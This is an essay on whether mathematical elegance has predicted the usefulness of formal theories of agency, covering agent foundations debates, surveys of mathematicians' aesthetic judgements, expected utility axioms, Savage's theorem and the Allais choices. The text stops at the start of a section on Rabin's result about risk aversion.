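# Has Mathematical Elegance Predicted Usefulness in Formal Theories of Agency?

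## What counts as elegance and what counts as use

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of how an agent believes, chooses, learns or steers. An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions that an observer can describe as serving a goal. People, companies and chess programs fit that description, and perhaps thermostats do too. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) shows that the boundary of this definition is unclear, using the example of a slime mould, a brainless organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. A control engineer models the mould as a web of feedback loops and a developmental biologist models it as a crowd of goal-directed parts, while a cognitive scientist may deny that it is an agent at all. Hallgren judges these models by how well they predict for the purpose at hand.

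Agent foundations is research that seeks the mathematics of agents in general, mostly to make powerful AI safe. Its practitioners prove theorems and seldom run experiments. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to formulate theorems, and reports never having felt the need for an experiment, partly because the powerful agents in question do not exist yet. Researchers therefore need another way to tell which theories are promising, and mathematical taste is an obvious candidate. Whether they should rely on it depends partly on whether the more elegant theories of agency have turned out to be the more useful ones.

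Most of the evidence comes from six theories. Under expected utility theory, an agent should choose the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Cybernetics and control theory explain how a system steers by feedback, measuring how far it is from a target and acting to reduce the gap. A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an ideal learner that averages over every environment a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones, and plans for the greatest expected reward. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects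 that marks an agent's decisions and goals, so a reader can work out what the agent has an incentive to do.

### An agent with an umbrella

Most of these theories draw on the same few ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces several of these ideas with the example of a walker who must decide whether to bring an umbrella.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely something is, or how confident the agent is of it. Say the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers: 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry but lugging an umbrella, 0 for getting wet. The expected value of a quantity is its average, with each possible value weighted by its probability. Applied to utilities, that gives:

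- take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker takes the umbrella. But this result depends on more than the order of the utilities. If they were 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes would keep their order, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 4.4, so leaving it would be the better act. The walker can freely change the unit and the zero point, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change which act is better.

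The 0.6 is the walker's prior, the probability assigned before any evidence comes in. Suppose the morning sky is clear on a quarter of rainy days and three quarters of dry ones. The probability of a clear sky and rain is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probability of a clear sky and no rain is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so a clear sky lowers the chance of rain to one third. With the first set of utilities, leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7. A cloudy sky raises the chance of rain to about 0.82, and leaving the umbrella is worth only 1.8. The walker therefore leaves the umbrella when the sky is clear and takes it when the sky is cloudy. This is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation or history. It averages 5.75 over all mornings, compared with 5 for carrying the umbrella every day.

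Instead of picking a number such as 0.6 by hand, the walker might average the forecasts of every possible weather-predicting program, giving shorter programs more weight. That prior is incomputable, meaning that no computer program can calculate it exactly, however long it runs, because no program can tell in every case whether another program will ever deliver its forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a short argument that incomputable quantities must exist. The possible programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no program that prints their digits. An agent with an incomputable rule can exist only in theory. Anyone who wants to use the rule needs an approximation, a method that a computer can run and that comes close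 to what the rule prescribes.

### Four features of elegance

Elegance is the degree to which a theory gets general, uniquely determined results from few and natural assumptions. These qualities do not always occur together. The mathematician Michael Atiyah held that elegance is more or less the same thing as simplicity. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2014) tested this by asking 255 mathematicians, over half of them doctoral students, to rate how well each of eighty adjectives described a proof they had recently read. The correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was 0.148, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was 0.078, which was not significantly different from zero. The ratings varied along four independent dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. The study covered proofs rather than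 theories of agency, and its volunteers were not a random sample, but the result is a good reason to judge the components of elegance separately.

The first criterion of elegance is having few assumptions. Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, notes that philosophers often reserve the word "elegance" for theories with fewer or more concise basic principles than their rivals. The second criterion is generality, which means covering more kinds of cases with the same amount of theory. The two can diverge, since a theory may need few assumptions only because it covers very little.

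Uniqueness is the sense that, once the assumptions are set, the result could not have been otherwise. James McAllister's *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof* lists "inevitability" among the marks that the mathematician G. H. Hardy found in beautiful theorems, and the physicist Steven Weinberg (1998) wrote that Einstein's general relativity appears almost logically inevitable. In the theory of choice, one can state uniqueness exactly. A theorem that fixes utilities up to the choice of unit and zero point is a stronger uniqueness result than one that fixes only the order of the outcomes.

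A theory can give a unique answer without being insensitive to arbitrary choices, as in the umbrella example. Given a prior and a utility function, expected utility theory yields one best act, or a tie. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the answer, but changing the prior can. Once the chance of rain drops below 0.5, the best act is to leave the umbrella at home. If nothing in the theory favors one prior over another, its unique answer depends on an arbitrary choice.

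The Turing machine is the standard example of a definition that escapes this trouble. Alan Turing described it in 1936 to capture what a human clerk can calculate by rote. A scanner moves along a paper tape one square at a time, reads and writes symbols from a finite alphabet, and follows a finite table of rules. Arbitrary-looking details, such as the single tape and the one-square moves, do not limit what the machine can calculate. For example, a machine that views a dozen squares and jumps several at once can calculate nothing more, because the plain machine can imitate each jump in small steps. Definitions with no tape also pick out the same functions. These include recursive functions, register machines, and Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, which works by repeated substitution of symbols. Kurt Gödel, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, saw the importance of Turing's concept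 in its "not depending on the formalism chosen", whereas logicians had managed to define provability and definability only relative to a given language.

Agreement of this kind is evidence that a definition is not just a product of its notation, but it does not prove that the definition captures the intended concept. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error shared by all the formalisms. An earlier candidate did fail. Some had hoped that the primitive recursive functions of 1923 covered everything calculable, but in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside them. The agreement also concerns only which functions a machine can compute, not how fast it computes them, which depends on its design. Computation may also be a poor guide to how well agency will formalise, because one reader who answered Altair at length suspects that computation is unique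 in how neatly it does so.

### Four kinds of use

A theory counts as useful here if it has documented benefits of at least one of four kinds. It may help someone predict behaviour, as when an economist forecasts which insurance policies people will buy. It may help an engineer build a system, such as an autopilot, or help an inspector check one by finding a fault or proving that there is none. These three kinds are practical use. The fourth is steering other research by supplying a definition, theorem or question that people in another line of work then rely on. Success at one kind is weak evidence of success at another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about many real choices, but these failures do not settle whether people ought to choose as it recommends.

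The survey of proofs provides weak evidence that the distinction between practical use and steering matters. "Beautiful" correlated moderately with "fruitful" (0.35) and "useful" (0.32) but hardly at all with "practical" (0.06), and its correlation with "applicable" (0.15) was not statistically significant. Mathematicians who call a proof useful presumably often mean that it is useful for doing more mathematics.

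Steering is also the easiest use to claim, because a citation is enough to support the claim. But researchers also cite out of courtesy, for contrast, or to motivate a paper in its introduction. Verifying the claim requires knowing whether the later work would have gone the same way without the theory, which nobody can observe. An autopilot can be tested by whether it keeps the aircraft level, but a line of research may never face an outside test, so a theory can produce a long chain of papers that benefits nobody beyond the people writing them. Nolan argues in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?* that fertility is desirable in a theory only because of other, more basic virtues. If that is right, steering deserves credit only in proportion to the value of what people found by following the theory.

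Even famous cases can be hard to classify. According to the encyclopedia, Turing wanted an idealised description of the human clerks whose job title was "computer", and he used it to attack the logical problem of whether a mechanical method can decide which formulas are provable. His work did influence machines, and his universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it from the tape, is a bare-bones model of nearly every modern digital computer. Altair writes that Turing worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers, but that purpose seems to have been added to the story afterwards.

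### A scale from 0 to 3

Coarse scores are enough to compare theories this different.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few assumptions | Long list, much of it made to fit | Several, some made to fit | A handful, with one or two hard to motivate | A handful, each natural on its own |
| Generality | One task | One family of tasks | Many fields, with large exclusions | Nearly any agent |
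| Uniqueness | Assumptions leave the answer open | They narrow it | They fix it once the user makes a further choice | They fix it up to a change of units |
| Insensitivity | A small change of set-up reverses the main results | Some results survive | Most survive, with known exceptions | Independent formalisms agree |
| Predicting behaviour | No documented case | Fits after the fact, or isolated tests | Repeated successful forecasts in one field | Routine forecasts in several fields |
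| Building systems | No documented case | Prototypes and demonstrations | Working systems in one area | Routine use in many industries |
| Checking systems | No documented case | Toy examples | Faults found or excluded in real systems | A standard part of inspection |
| Steering research | No documented case | Citations and acknowledgements | Later results that depend on its theorems or definitions | A whole field that works in its terms |

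The Turing machine would get a 3 for insensitivity. The scores show only rank order, as on Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, where topaz (8) scratches talc (1) but is not eight times as hard. The sum of a theory's scores would therefore have no clear meaning, and two careful judges could easily differ by a point. A 0 for use means only that nobody has documented a case, so one may still exist.

### Foresight and hindsight

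Ratings of elegance are worth little if success has already influenced them. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein tested how far reputation affects such ratings by showing about 200 mathematicians the same short geometry proof and telling half of them that it came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a celebrated anthology of beautiful proofs. On an aesthetic scale from 4 to 20, pure mathematicians who were told the source gave the proof 12.69 on average, against 10.55 from those who were not. Applied mathematicians showed no such effect, probably because the anthology means less to them. Ratings of the proof's utility, intricacy and precision did not change either, so the effect was specific to aesthetic ratings. There is not always a firm consensus for reputation to distort, since they had already found wide disagreement about the qualities of a single proof in *Diversity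 in Proof Appraisal*.

Decades in textbooks are a much stronger recommendation for a theory than one line naming an anthology. McAllister has proposed that scientists gradually come to see successful theories as beautiful. If he is right, a poll taken today would show a correlation between elegance and usefulness even if elegance had predicted nothing. A better test is what people said when the theory was new, and such testimony survives for the Turing machine. Church reported in a letter of November 1935 that Gödel had regarded Church's definition of calculability as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel seems to have accepted the idea only after seeing Turing's version. Church conceded in 1937 that Turing's version had the advantage of being immediately recognizable as right. Both men made these judgments before anyone had built a stored-program computer. Early testimony is also biased,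 since much of it comes from inventors and their friends, but they could not have known how useful the theory would prove.

Usefulness has the opposite problem, because it takes time to appear. Keas classes fruitfulness and applicability as "diachronic" virtues, which a theory can acquire only as people work with it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for expected utility in 1944, while logical induction dates from 2016. A low score for use after ten years is weaker evidence against a theory than the same score after eighty. Comparing how useful each theory was at the same age is fairer, but the newer one still has an advantage because people could use fast computers to work with it from the start.

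## Why elegance might predict usefulness, and why it might only seem to

Most people who trust mathematical taste have the history of physics in mind. Physicists have repeatedly taken mathematics that others developed for its beauty and found that it described the world very accurately. If that was more than luck, researchers who study agents might hope for the same. But the record may look better than it is, because beautiful failures are easy to forget and people may learn to see beauty in whatever has worked.

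### Wigner's argument from physics

The physicist Eugene Wigner, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), gave the classic version of the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians invent most advanced concepts because these permit ingenious and beautiful reasoning. Nothing in everyday experience suggests them.
2. Physicists find that they need some of these concepts to state the laws of nature.
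3. Laws stated in this way prove far more accurate than the observations behind them gave anyone a right to expect.
4. So mathematics that people chose for its beauty and ease of manipulation is the correct language for physics, for reasons nobody understands.

Complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, are one such concept. Mathematicians prized them for the theorems they made possible, and they turned out to be nearly necessary for quantum mechanics. As for accuracy, Newton could verify his law of gravity only to about 4%, but later physicists found it accurate to within 0.0001%.

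Helium is a more surprising case. Werner Heisenberg's first rules for calculating with atoms made sense only for regular, repeating motions, and helium's two electrons do not move that way. Max Born noticed that the rules had the same form as the rules for multiplying matrices, tables of numbers that mathematicians had already studied. Physicists rewrote the theory with matrices and applied it to helium anyway. The energy they calculated agreed with the measured energy to within one part in ten million.

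These are all successes, and Wigner does not count failures. He concedes that physics uses only a fraction of all mathematical concepts, and that some theories physicists know to be false are alarmingly accurate. He also stresses how little the laws cover. Newton's laws give a planet's acceleration once someone knows where everything is, but they do not explain why the planet is there. In his view, physicists predict machines best because the builder of a radar set or a reactor can arrange for all the relevant quantities to be known. That gives some hope for theories of artificial agents, because engineers could in principle build such agents to match the mathematics. It gives less hope for theories of people, or of neural networks that engineers train without designing each part.

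### Simplicity, truth and noise

Wigner thought many of the concepts mathematicians love are far from simple, so the case for simplicity needs its own arguments. The plainest is that adding assumptions can never make a theory more probable. If a theory has a 0.3 chance of being true, and an extra assumption has a 0.5 chance of being true given the theory, the chance that both are true is only 0.15. But this argument compares a theory only with longer versions of itself, and it favours theories with hardly any content.

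A better argument is that a correct prediction supports a theory more strongly when the theory rules out more of the alternatives. Suppose a rigid theory allows ten equally likely results of an experiment, and a flexible one allows those ten and ninety more, all equally likely. If one of the ten occurs, the rigid theory gave it a probability of 0.1 and the flexible theory only 0.01, so the result favours the rigid theory by ten to one. A simple theory has this advantage only if its simplicity makes it rigid, and it is refuted if one of the other ninety results occurs.

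Simple theories are also less likely to fit noise as if it were a pattern. Suppose a scientist fits a curve to *n* noisy measurements by adjusting *k* numbers in its formula to minimize the squared errors. If the noise has an average squared size of 1 and the curve can follow the true trend, the average squared error is about 1 − *k*/*n* on those measurements and 1 + *k*/*n* on new measurements at the same points. With twenty measurements and two adjustable numbers, the errors are 0.9 and 1.1. With ten adjustable numbers, they are 0.5 and 1.5, so the more complicated curve fits the original data much better but predicts new data worse.

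This argument supports elegant theories of agency less than it seems to, because a theory can have few assumptions and still leave a great deal to adjust. For example, an economist who may pick any utility function after watching someone's choices has few axioms but plenty of freedom to fit noise. The argument is also about prediction, while many theories of agency recommend how an agent ought to choose.

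Even if simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true, the theory may still be unlikely. A critic in the comments on Altair's *Agent foundations* points out that infinitely many short, tidy sets of rules do not describe the world. Simplicity could raise a theory's probability tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the theory would still probably be false.

### Simple parts and tall structures

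A theory can be useful without being exactly true, if people can apply it and combine it with other things. Users of a simple theory have fewer quantities to measure, and they can more easily work out what will happen when they combine it with another theory.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made a related argument about precision. A programmer who writes "x + y" can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the circuits underneath. Engineers can stack many such layers, from logic gates up to search engines, only because each layer behaves almost exactly as described. If each of ten layers works as described 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole stack works about 90% of the time. At 90% per layer, it works about 35% of the time. Shah concludes that people can use an imprecise theory to build things one level above it but will struggle to go two levels up.

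Daniel Filan, another researcher, objected that computers work even though transistors sometimes fail, because designers allow for some failures. So a theory with known margins of error may also support several layers built on top of it. He also gave examples of vague theories that people have built on, such as theories of management and the liberal theory of government. Shah counted these examples as building one level up.

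Both were talking about precision, which is different from elegance. A table of measured steel strengths is precise enough to build bridges with, but it isn't elegant. Elegance helps here mainly when it comes with precision, as when a theorem determines an answer exactly.

### Taste that follows success

Taste may also help people decide where to look. The mathematician Márton Balázs (2026), in *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, writes that an intuition for beauty has guided people through a vast number of possible constructions and theorems. No one can try them all, so even a weak guide would be useful. Balázs thinks language models are still very far from having a useful sense of beauty, but accepts that they have produced spectacular results. Those results count somewhat against the idea that mathematical discovery needs taste, although solving a problem someone has already posed may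 take less taste than choosing the problem.

The philosopher James McAllister proposes that scientists learn their aesthetic preferences from the success of theories, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. In his model, a scientific community gives a weight to each feature it finds attractive in a theory, such as letting people picture the process the theory describes. A feature's weight goes up when theories with it succeed and down when theories without it do better. *Aesthetics in Science*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, traces the idea to what psychologists call the exposure effect, in which people tend to like a thing more the more often they meet it.

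If McAllister is right, taste is a rough summary of what has worked, so it should help somewhat as long as new problems resemble old ones. But in that case success also makes a theory look more elegant, and exposure alone could do the same for a theory that is widely taught but not very useful.

The ancient Greeks already preferred simple theories, and scientists still do, which fits the model less well. If this preference only followed recent success, it should have changed more over time, unless simple theories have kept succeeding throughout.

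Researchers who study agents have little success in their own field to learn from. Most of them acquired their taste from mathematics, physics or computer science, so they are applying lessons that nobody has tested on agents.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that reliance on beauty has misled even physicists. Many of her colleagues expected supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner, partly for its symmetry and partly because it would remove a numerical coincidence they found ugly. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the expected partners. On McAllister's account, such failures should happen now and then. Symmetry had served physicists very well in the twentieth century, so they gave it a heavy weight, and they were slow to reduce that weight when experiments became rare and expensive.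 Beauty may still have been a useful guide earlier, but the failure shows that a good record in one period may not carry over into the next, even within a single field.

Nate Showell, commenting on *Agent foundations*, extends Hossenfelder's complaint. He thinks string theorists chose to study extreme energies and agent foundations researchers chose to study idealised superintelligent systems, and that experiments can't reach either subject. Altair denies that he is working on idealised superintelligence and says he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

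There is little direct evidence on whether scientists' aesthetic taste predicts success. Ivanova, Ritz and colleagues interviewed 215 scientists in four countries about beauty in their experimental work and sorted the answers into six categories of aesthetic experience. Such interviews can show that beauty matters to scientists, but not whether it predicts which work will succeed.

### Counting the forgotten theories

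People can remember successes accurately and still badly misjudge how often elegant theories succeed. Suppose 2% of 1,000 elegant theories prove useful, and people remember 90% of the useful ones and 5% of the useless ones. They would remember 18 useful theories and 49 useless ones, so about 27% of the theories they remember would be useful.

| | Theories | Share remembered | Number remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
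| Useful | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Useless | 980 | 5% | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 67 |

Of the 67 theories that people remember, 18 (27%) are useful. Someone who judged by these alone would think elegant theories are more than ten times as successful as they are.

Selective memory creates a false link between elegance and usefulness only if people remember elegant and inelegant theories differently. If 1,000 inelegant theories had the same 2% success rate and people remembered them in the same way, they would also seem to succeed 27% of the time. But useful inelegant methods might end up as nameless rules of thumb, and people might remember only 40% of them. They would then remember 8 useful and 49 useless inelegant theories, a success rate of 14%. Elegant theories would seem almost twice as successful, even though the true rates are the same.

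The critic in the comments on *Agent foundations*, whose name the site no longer shows, makes the selection argument about the field itself. The critic says people hear about pure mathematics that later became useful because it makes a good story, but not about the rest, and is sure that the great majority of pure mathematics will never have practical uses. Admirers of theory cite Einstein's certainty that general relativity was correct whatever the astronomers measured. The critic responds that this is only one story, from physics, which may be a poor model for the study of minds.

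Another commenter, aysja, agreed that there are selection effects but replied that most experiments are forgotten too, so the argument does not apply only to theory. Aysja added that base rates leave out how valuable the successes were, giving examples such as Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja thinks philosophical and mathematical work of this kind accounts for a very large share of all scientific progress.

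The point about value is correct but incomplete. If each of the 1,000 theories takes one unit of effort, the 20 successes are worth more than the total effort as long as they average more than 50 units each. The theory of computation was surely worth more than 50 times the effort Turing put into it. But the average is hard to estimate from a list of famous successes, because people remember large successes better than small ones, which is the same selection effect. Elegant theories also have to be compared with other uses of the same effort. If some other kind of research succeeds 10% of the time with successes worth 30 units, it produces 3 units of value per unit of effort, and elegant theories would need successes worth 150 units each to match it.

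The critic's own answer was that the theories on the list succeeded because scientists checked early versions against experiments, repaired some and threw others away. In the example, nobody benefits unless somebody can tell the 20 from the 980. The critic added that working without experiments, which Altair defends for the early stages of his work, has "failed universally". That is too strong, since no experiment corrected Turing's definition of computation. But a calculable function that no Turing machine could compute would have refuted the definition, just as Ackermann's function had refuted an earlier proposal.

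### More like momentum or more like fitness

All of this assumes that an elegant theory could fit agency. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned that assumption in September 2018, when he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality", according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. The phrase refers to the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever else is true of it. Fitness, roughly the number of descendants an organism can expect to leave, has no such formula. To calculate it from a beetle's traits, a biologist would have to describe nearly the whole beetle and its surroundings.

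Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, because brains are messy and so are neural networks, the closest thing to brains anyone has built. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less optimistic about using it to describe thought.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that biologists do study evolution with mathematics and that fitness is a perfectly good quantity to use. A small example shows how both can be right. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and half are pale. Each dark moth leaves three offspring, each pale moth leaves one, and offspring have their parents' colour. The dark share then rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in one generation. The same arithmetic works for any inherited trait in any species, but someone has to supply those offspring numbers, and explaining them takes knowledge of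 birds, tree bark and much else.

Kosoy argued more broadly that a simple theory can cover a whole class of things even when every member of the class is complicated. Nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets might describe which shapes of continent are possible. Similarly, a theory of intelligence would describe the range of possible minds without explaining the peculiarities of the human brain. She expects it to be simple because people need rules of good reasoning to discover physics, which makes those rules even more fundamental than physics. Ngo was not persuaded by this last step, because people use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses even though mathematics is far more complicated than the game. He seems to be right that a tool for understanding something need not be simpler than the thing, but Kosoy's claim about classes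 does not depend on her argument about physics.

They also disagreed about what the theory would be good for. Ngo wrote that true mathematical models of evolution do not help anyone build better birds. Kosoy offered cryptography as a counterexample. In the 1960s someone could reasonably have said that making secure codes was too messy for theory to help much. Designers can now show that many different protocols are secure if a few mathematical conjectures hold, some of which have a lot of evidence behind them. However, people design codes and can design them to suit the proof.

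Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, accepted that rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but did not think this mattered much. In his view, biologists wanted a theory of evolution even though no one can write down an organism's fitness, and people who study agents should want something similar. Shah's argument about layers challenges this answer. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs the argument in three premises: that people can rarely build two or more levels above an imprecise theory, that real AI systems are at least two levels above the mathematics of agents, and that this mathematics will always be imprecise. Someone who shares Demski's hopes has to reject one of these premises or settle for a theory that gives researchers insight but no way to build anything.

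In reply to Demski, Ngo restated his doubt in a form he came to prefer, separating the question of how lawful intelligence is from the question of whether it has a well-defined limit. A biologist can say that one beetle is fitter than another without believing in a perfectly fit beetle. Likewise, one mind may be more intelligent than another even if "perfect rationality" has no definite meaning. This version of the doubt applies most strongly to theories that define an ideal agent first and then look for approximations, but it still allows for a theory of how limited agents improve.

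Ngo has since changed his mind. In a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, he wrote that he now endorses something very close to rationality realism, and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He could draw on the comparisons to momentum and fitness when he held each view, so they probably cannot settle the matter by themselves.

Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on the same post, thinks the shape of the eventual theory is an open question. Agency may turn out to resemble the complex systems in biology, where scientists can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest. He mentions Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal sixteen times as heavy uses about eight times as much energy. Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived the law from the networks that carry resources around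 a body. Biologists had measured animals' mass and energy use decades earlier, so West's group knew what relationship they had to explain.

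## Expected utility theory

Expected utility theory is the oldest of the six, so it has had the longest time to prove useful. Daniel Bernoulli published the central idea in 1738. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he considered a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. The average prize is 10,000 ducats, but while a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 for the ticket, a pauper can't. Bernoulli concluded that an extra ducat is worth less to people who already have many.

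For two centuries the rule had little behind it except plausibility, and it was unclear why anyone should average utilities instead of, say, picking the option with the least bad worst case. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added the full proof in the second edition (1947). They openly wanted elegance, writing that the axioms should be few, that the system should be as simple and transparent as possible, and that each axiom should have an intuitive meaning that lets a reader judge it directly. They also expected economists to suspect that they had proved too much from so little, and replied that they had practically defined utility as the thing that one may average.

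### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if the agent is indifferent between them. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for a lottery that yields A with probability *p* and otherwise B. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the axioms amount to this:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
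- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability *p*, *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any C and any *p*.

The independence axiom is mainly responsible for the expected utility form. It implies, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water, because the water is the same in both.

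All four axioms are open to dispute. Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare, for example, teaching two more people to read with helping two more people live to sixty. Continuity implies that some tiny risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people deny this when asked, but they would accept the small risk of dying while crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

### From preferences to numbers

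A representation theorem is a proof that anything obeying certain axioms behaves as if it had a certain mathematical form. In expected utility theory, an agent that obeys the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the average of a utility function, and the proof also gives a way to measure that function.

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An interviewer assigns Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities. The interviewer adjusts the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

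The general proof has the same structure:

1. Completeness and transitivity put all the outcomes in order, from worst to best.
2. Continuity guarantees that each outcome has a matching lottery between the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the outcome's utility.
3. Independence lets the theorist replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery, without changing how much the agent likes the whole.
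4. Only the best and worst outcomes are left, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each prize's probability times its utility. That sum is the expected utility.
5. An agent who obeys independence prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and so ranks lotteries by expected utility.

For the traveller, a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam is as good as a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff, so a 0.4 chance of Cardiff is slightly better. Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility obeys all four axioms.

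Completeness and transitivity alone would fix only the order of the cities. Adding the other two axioms also fixes the numbers, except for the zero point and the unit. The traveller could label the cities 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1, but not 1, 2 and 5. This is an unusually strong result from four short assumptions, but it doesn't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers might answer every question identically even though one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad of the three cities.

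### Savage's probabilities

People rarely know the odds outside casinos. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather records, but still has to judge how well they apply that day. Leonard Savage addressed this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by deriving the probabilities from preferences too.

The method infers probabilities from choices between bets. An urn holds 100 balls, 60 of them red. If the walker with the umbrella is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on drawing a red ball, with the same prize for either, then the walker acts as if the probability of rain is 0.6. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms has exactly one such set of probabilities, along with a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926 but never gave a full proof.

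Savage's theorem is more general than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but its assumptions are less elegant. There are more of them, and some are less natural. One is that changing the size of the prize must not change which event the agent would rather bet on. Another is that the agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including one that gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Other axioms are there mainly to make the proof work, such as one that requires that the agent can divide the world into sufficiently unlikely events.

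The axioms also allow almost any prior. Someone who is 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese can satisfy all of them, as long as their bets are consistent with one another.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais, a French economist, published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with moderate prizes. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family then took home about 3,000 a month.

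| | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, otherwise nothing | 18% |
| | B: 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second choice | C: 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| | D: 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Sixty-one per cent of the respondents chose both B and C. No utility function allows that. Write *u*(*x*) for the utility of *x* pounds and set *u*(0) = 0. Choosing B over A means that

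*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400), so 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.33*u*(2,500).

Choosing C over D means that 0.33*u*(2,500) > 0.34*u*(2,400), which is the exact opposite.

Both choices can be described as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay 2,400 whichever option the person picks. In the second, they pay nothing either way. The two choices are identical on the other 34 tickets. Under the independence axiom, tickets 35 to 100 should not affect which option a person prefers, but for most people they do, because in the first choice they make option B certain to pay 2,400.

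Kahneman and Tversky found the same effect in a simpler pair of questions. Eighty per cent of 95 people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The first preference implies that 3,000 has more than four fifths of the utility of 4,000, and the second implies that it has less. With losses the first preference reversed, and 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

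These questions were hypothetical, which Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged as a weakness. But they found essentially the same pattern in Stockholm and Michigan, and the contradiction doesn't depend on assumptions about the respondents' utility functions.

In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's replacement for expected utility theory, people assign value to gains and losses from a reference point instead of to their total wealth, and they feel losses more strongly than gains. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the probabilities for very unlikely events and lower for most others. The theory fits people's choices better, but it is less elegant because the shapes of its curves come from data and the theorist has to decide what the reference point is.

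### Refusing a small bet

The Allais choices break the independence axiom. A different problem concerns caution, which economists since Bernoulli have normally attributed to the falling value of each extra dollar. In *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation fails for ordinary bets.

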